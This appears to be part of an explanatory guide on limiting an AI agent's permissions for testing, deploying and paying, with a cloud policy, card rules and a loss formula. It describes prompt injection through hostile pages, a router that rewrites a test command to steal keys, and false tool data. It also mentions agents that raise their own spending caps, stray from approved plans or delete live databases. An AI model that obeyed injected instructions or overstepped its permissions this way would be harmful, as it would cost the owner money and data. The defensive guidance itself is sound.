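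| A plan | Cloud changes; larger coding jobs | Investigations whose next step depends on what the agent finds |
| Only irreversible steps | Work in a sandbox or a test system, with good backups | Work with private data, since even reading it can lead to a leak |

A budget replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Circle's *custom policies* page describes caps per transaction, day, week and month, which limit the loss even if nobody reviews individual payments. Parkinson and colleagues propose a permission budget under which the owner would receive one combined request when the budget ran out. The wallet experiment shows why the agent must not be able to approve an increase to its own budget.

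Plans are easier to judge than commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the gap suggests that users do read the plans. Unlike a Terraform plan, a plan written by a model only describes what the agent intends to do, and the agent may depart from it after reading a hostile web page. Approving such a plan adds security only if the agent's permissions are limited to what the plan needs.

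Long plans also benefit from checks along the way. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

For most coding work, the owner can require approval only for steps that are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent ask for approval when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and otherwise favour drafts, trial runs and deletions to a recycle bin. Fixed rules should determine which steps count as irreversible, since the agent may misjudge them. Sending a file should count as irreversible even when the recipient is approved, as the auditor example shows.

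Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

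The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made its request. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. The web shop's owner would do better to choose "never" for deleting the customer database, and change the rule personally in the rare case that it must be deleted.

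## A worked permission plan for an agent that tests, deploys and pays

The web shop's agent has to fix a failing test, deploy the fix and renew the shop's domain for $12. The owner can run each job as a separate session with its own permissions. If the agent reads a hostile web page while testing, that page won't be in the conversation when the agent deploys or pays. This example assumes the shop keeps its code on GitHub, runs its site and customer database on AWS, and pays with a virtual card (a card number without a plastic card).

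### Permissions for each job

| | Test | Deploy | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Edit code, run tests, propose a change | Ask the pipeline to publish an approved change; read the result | Renew one domain for one year |
| Resources | The project folder and a test database of invented customers | The live site, but not the customer database, secrets or backups | One registrar account and one card |
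| Credential lifetime | One session, for a test key that a broker holds | One hour, for a role that only the pipeline can use | One hour for the registrar token, if the registrar allows it; one payment for the card |
| Network access | The package registry and listed documentation sites | GitHub for the agent; AWS for the pipeline | The registrar's tool server |
| Spending limit | $0 | $0, and the role cannot create servers | $12 |
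| Approval rule | None inside the sandbox; the owner approves anything outside it | The owner approves each release | The owner creates a card for each renewal |
| Way to undo | Restore the files from a copy of the Git history | Publish the previous version; restore damaged data from a separate backup | Ask for a refund or dispute the charge |

The agent never holds a credential for the live site, because the pipeline publishes to it. The agent doesn't see the card number either, because the owner enters it in the registrar account.

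The registrar token may be the weakest part of the plan. If the registrar doesn't offer a token limited to renewals, a thief who stole the agent's token might be able to redirect the shop's domain, which would cost the shop far more than $12. Without a renewal-only token, the owner should renew the domain by hand, which takes a few minutes a year.

### The cloud policy

```
role: publish-web-shop

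who can use it:  a GitHub pipeline run from
                 repository "web-shop", environment "prod"
session length:  1 hour

allow:   publish a new version     on web-shop-live
allow:   read deployment status    on web-shop-live
refuse:  everything else
```

The shop doesn't have to store an AWS key for this. GitHub signs a statement for each pipeline run, naming the repository and the environment, and AWS exchanges the statement for temporary credentials if it matches the policy. The credentials last one hour by default, and the owner can extend this to 12.

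When a pipeline uses an environment, the signed statement names the environment instead of the branch (a separate line of code changes). The owner therefore has to set in GitHub which branch can deploy to "prod", and make sure the agent can't merge changes into that branch. GitHub's documentation also includes a looser example policy that accepts any branch or environment in the repository. With that policy, the agent could create its own branch and use the live role from there.

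For repositories created after 15 July 2026, the statement has a new format that includes permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. A policy copied from an older guide won't match the new format, so the deployment will fail until somebody corrects the policy.

If something goes wrong, the owner can cancel every current session of the role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this also blocks sessions started in roughly the next 30 seconds, but not later ones. A compromised pipeline could request new credentials a minute later, so the owner should stop the pipeline first and then cancel its sessions.

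### The payment rule

```
card for this renewal:
    cancel after 1 payment
    total limit $12, never resets

for each payment request:
    approve if  the payee is the registrar
           and  the amount is at most $12
           and  the renewal is still due
    otherwise decline

if the check gives no answer:  decline
```

The card issuer enforces the first part. In a similar example from Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, a business creates a card limited to the price of the flight a user has chosen. The second part is a small program that the owner runs where the agent can't access it. Stripe contacts this program before approving each payment.

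The owner needs the program mainly to check the payee, because Stripe's built-in settings can restrict a card to certain countries and types of business, but restricting it to particular merchants is still in private preview, according to *Issuing spending controls*. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* explains that if the owner hasn't set up a checking program, Stripe approves any payment that passes its other checks. If the program doesn't respond within two seconds, a timeout setting determines whether the payment is approved, and the owner should set it to decline.

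A total limit of exactly $12 could also make the $12 renewal fail. Some merchants test a card with a hold of up to $1 before charging it, and Stripe counts approved holds towards the total. The owner could raise the total to $13 and keep the limit on a single payment at $12.

A shop that doesn't want to run its own program could use Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how the owner reviews each request on the web or a phone before the agent receives a one-time card. Link can limit the card's amount, currency and merchant.

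### The largest loss under a spending cap

A single-use card suits a yearly renewal. If the agent also makes small purchases every day, the owner may prefer a card with a cap that resets, such as $50 a day. Losses can then exceed $50, because misuse can continue after the cap resets.

Let C be the cap, w the length of the calendar window after which it resets, and t the time for which somebody can misuse the credential. Misuse that starts just before a reset uses up one window almost immediately. The remaining time can touch at most t/w further windows, rounded up:

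```
windows touched ≤ ⌈t / w⌉ + 1
largest loss    ≤ C × (⌈t / w⌉ + 1)

t = the shorter of  (time until the owner revokes the credential,
                     time until the credential expires)
```

Suppose misuse starts at 23:00 on Monday and the owner cancels the card 36 hours later, at 11:00 on Wednesday. The thief can spend $50 on each of three calendar days, or $150 in total. If the credential expires after an hour, misuse can still run from 23:30 to 00:30 and cost $100.

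A rolling cap limits the total over any 24 hours, so waiting until midnight doesn't help the thief. The 36 hours fit within two 24-hour periods, so the thief can spend at most twice the cap in that time, and at most the cap itself in the single hour.

| How the $50 cap works | 36 hours to revocation | One-hour credential |
|---|---|---|
| Resets at midnight | $150 | $100 |
| Applies to any 24 hours | $100 | $50 |
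| Never resets | $50 | $50 |

The owner needs to know which kind of cap the card has. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes limits over "a rolling period", but the more detailed page on spending controls says all date-based limits start at midnight UTC, so the owner should plan for the higher figures. A new Stripe card with no limit set has a default cap of $500 a day, which would allow a loss of $1,500 over the same 36 hours.

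The expiry time limits the agent's access only if renewing the credential requires fresh authorisation. An agent that can request a new one-hour credential whenever the old one expires can continue until the owner intervenes. A card's printed expiry date doesn't reliably stop payments either, because Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards. To stop those charges, the owner has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder.

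Spending can slightly exceed even a correctly set cap. Stripe's running total can be up to 30 seconds out of date, so a rapid burst of payments might exceed the cap before the total updates. Merchants can also add tips and fees later. A low limit on each payment reduces overspending from a burst but doesn't prevent merchants from adding these charges.

The formula also works only if something outside the agent enforces the cap. An instruction to spend no more than $50 a day doesn't guarantee that, and neither does a cap that the agent can raise, as in the wallet experiment by Breckenridge and colleagues. *Agent cards*, from the financial technology company Mercury, describes a better arrangement, in which only a person using the web or mobile app can create an agent's card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and customers can't turn these rules off. Stripe leaves more to the owner. Some accounts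 let an agent create cards through Stripe's MCP server, which could let it get around the cap on any one card.

The formula covers only money spent through the card. It does not limit the losses from a deleted customer database or a leaked secret, and cancelling the card would not undo either one.

### Four failures

| Failure | What the plan blocks | Damage that remains | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
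| A router rewrites a test command | Access to live credentials and unlisted servers | Stolen or sabotaged project code | The owner, when reviewing the change |
| A tool server returns false data | A second payment, or a price above $12 | A renewal that never happened | The owner, by checking the public domain record |
| The model mistakes production for a test system | Direct deletion of the live database or servers | Approved code that damages customer records | The owner, through alerts; customers, if the site fails |
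| A seller charges twice | A second ordinary card payment | A charge that bypasses approval | The owner, through an alert or statement |

**A router rewrites a command.** Suppose the owner uses a cheap router for testing and a direct connection for the other jobs, and the router replaces `npm test` with a command that searches for keys and uploads them. The built-in permission modes that Fu and colleagues tested blocked none of the injected commands, so the sandbox has to prevent the theft. It contains no live credentials for the command to find, and it blocks connections to unlisted servers.

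The router can still read the shop's code and change the agent's edits. An edit that removes a security protection can pass every test, as the Django experiment by Luo and colleagues showed. The owner should therefore read the changed lines on GitHub before approving the release. The agent's summary came through the same router, so the owner can't rely on it.

**A tool server returns false data.** If the registrar's server reports that a successful renewal failed, the agent may try again, but the card will decline the second payment. The card will also decline an inflated price if the owner has set the limit carefully. Srivastava and Paul describe a seller with the correct domain and payment address that charges 30% above its own listed price and passes every identity check. For a $12 renewal, the seller would charge $15.60, which is over the limit. But if the listed price were $9 and the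 owner had rounded the limit up to $12, the seller could charge $11.70 and still pass every check.

A false report of success could do more harm. The agent would tell the owner that the job was done, and months later the domain would expire and the shop would go offline. The public record of domain registrations shows the real expiry date, so the owner should check it there.

**The model mistakes production for a test system.** The agent has no login for the live database during a test session, so an attempt to delete it would fail. The pipeline's role can't delete the database either, and a deletion lock adds another barrier.

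The agent can still do damage through the code it writes. The shop's site has its own database login, which it needs to save orders and update customer records. If the agent adds a cleanup step meant for test data and the owner approves it, the live site could delete real orders using that login. Restricting the pipeline's role doesn't prevent this. The site's login should at least be unable to drop whole tables, and the owner will need the separate backup to recover from other damage to the data.

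**A seller charges twice.** The owner shouldn't rely on the agent to refuse, because seven of the 12 models tested by Chen and colleagues paid at least once for data they had already bought. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes a single-use card that cancels itself after the first approved payment of more than $1 and declines later requests.

The exception is a force post, in which a merchant collects money without asking for approval first. Card network rules require Stripe to process it even if the card has been cancelled, so neither the $12 limit nor the owner's program can stop it. The owner would have to dispute the charge, which Stripe allows for 110 days after the transaction clears.

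Duplicates can also come from an agent that retries after an error. For purchases through Link, Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* recommends an idempotency key, a label that the agent reuses when it repeats a request for the same purchase. This makes genuine retries safe, but it doesn't stop a seller from charging again.

### The order in which to add the controls

A small team will need more than an afternoon to set all this up, so it can add the agent's jobs one at a time, each once its controls are in place.

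1. **Back up the customer database under a separate identity, and practise restoring it.** Deleted data may be impossible to replace, and an agent isn't the only thing that can delete it. The team should add the deletion lock at the same time.
2. **Remove live credentials from the laptop.** The team should also replace any that an agent or router may already have read. This costs little and would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.
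3. **Turn on the sandbox and restrict its network access.** The agent can now start testing code.
4. **Move deployment to a pipeline with a one-hour role and the owner's approval.** The agent can now propose releases.
5. **Create a single-use card with a total limit.** Before the first real payment, the team can use Srivastava and Paul's software to test the agent against simulated sellers that overcharge or provoke repeat payments. These tests run offline and spend no money.
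6. **Set up alerts and time a practice revocation.** The time to revocation has to include the hours before anyone notices a problem. If nobody reads alerts at weekends, 36 hours may be optimistic.
7. **Add the payee check, a policy gate and a local log.** The gate that Liu and colleagues tested stopped only simple attacks, so it shouldn't delay the earlier steps.

Giving the agent one set of permissions for all three jobs would save time but lose most of the reduction in exposure that Noyan measured. With only three familiar jobs, the team can write a separate list for each by hand and correct the lists after a few trial runs.
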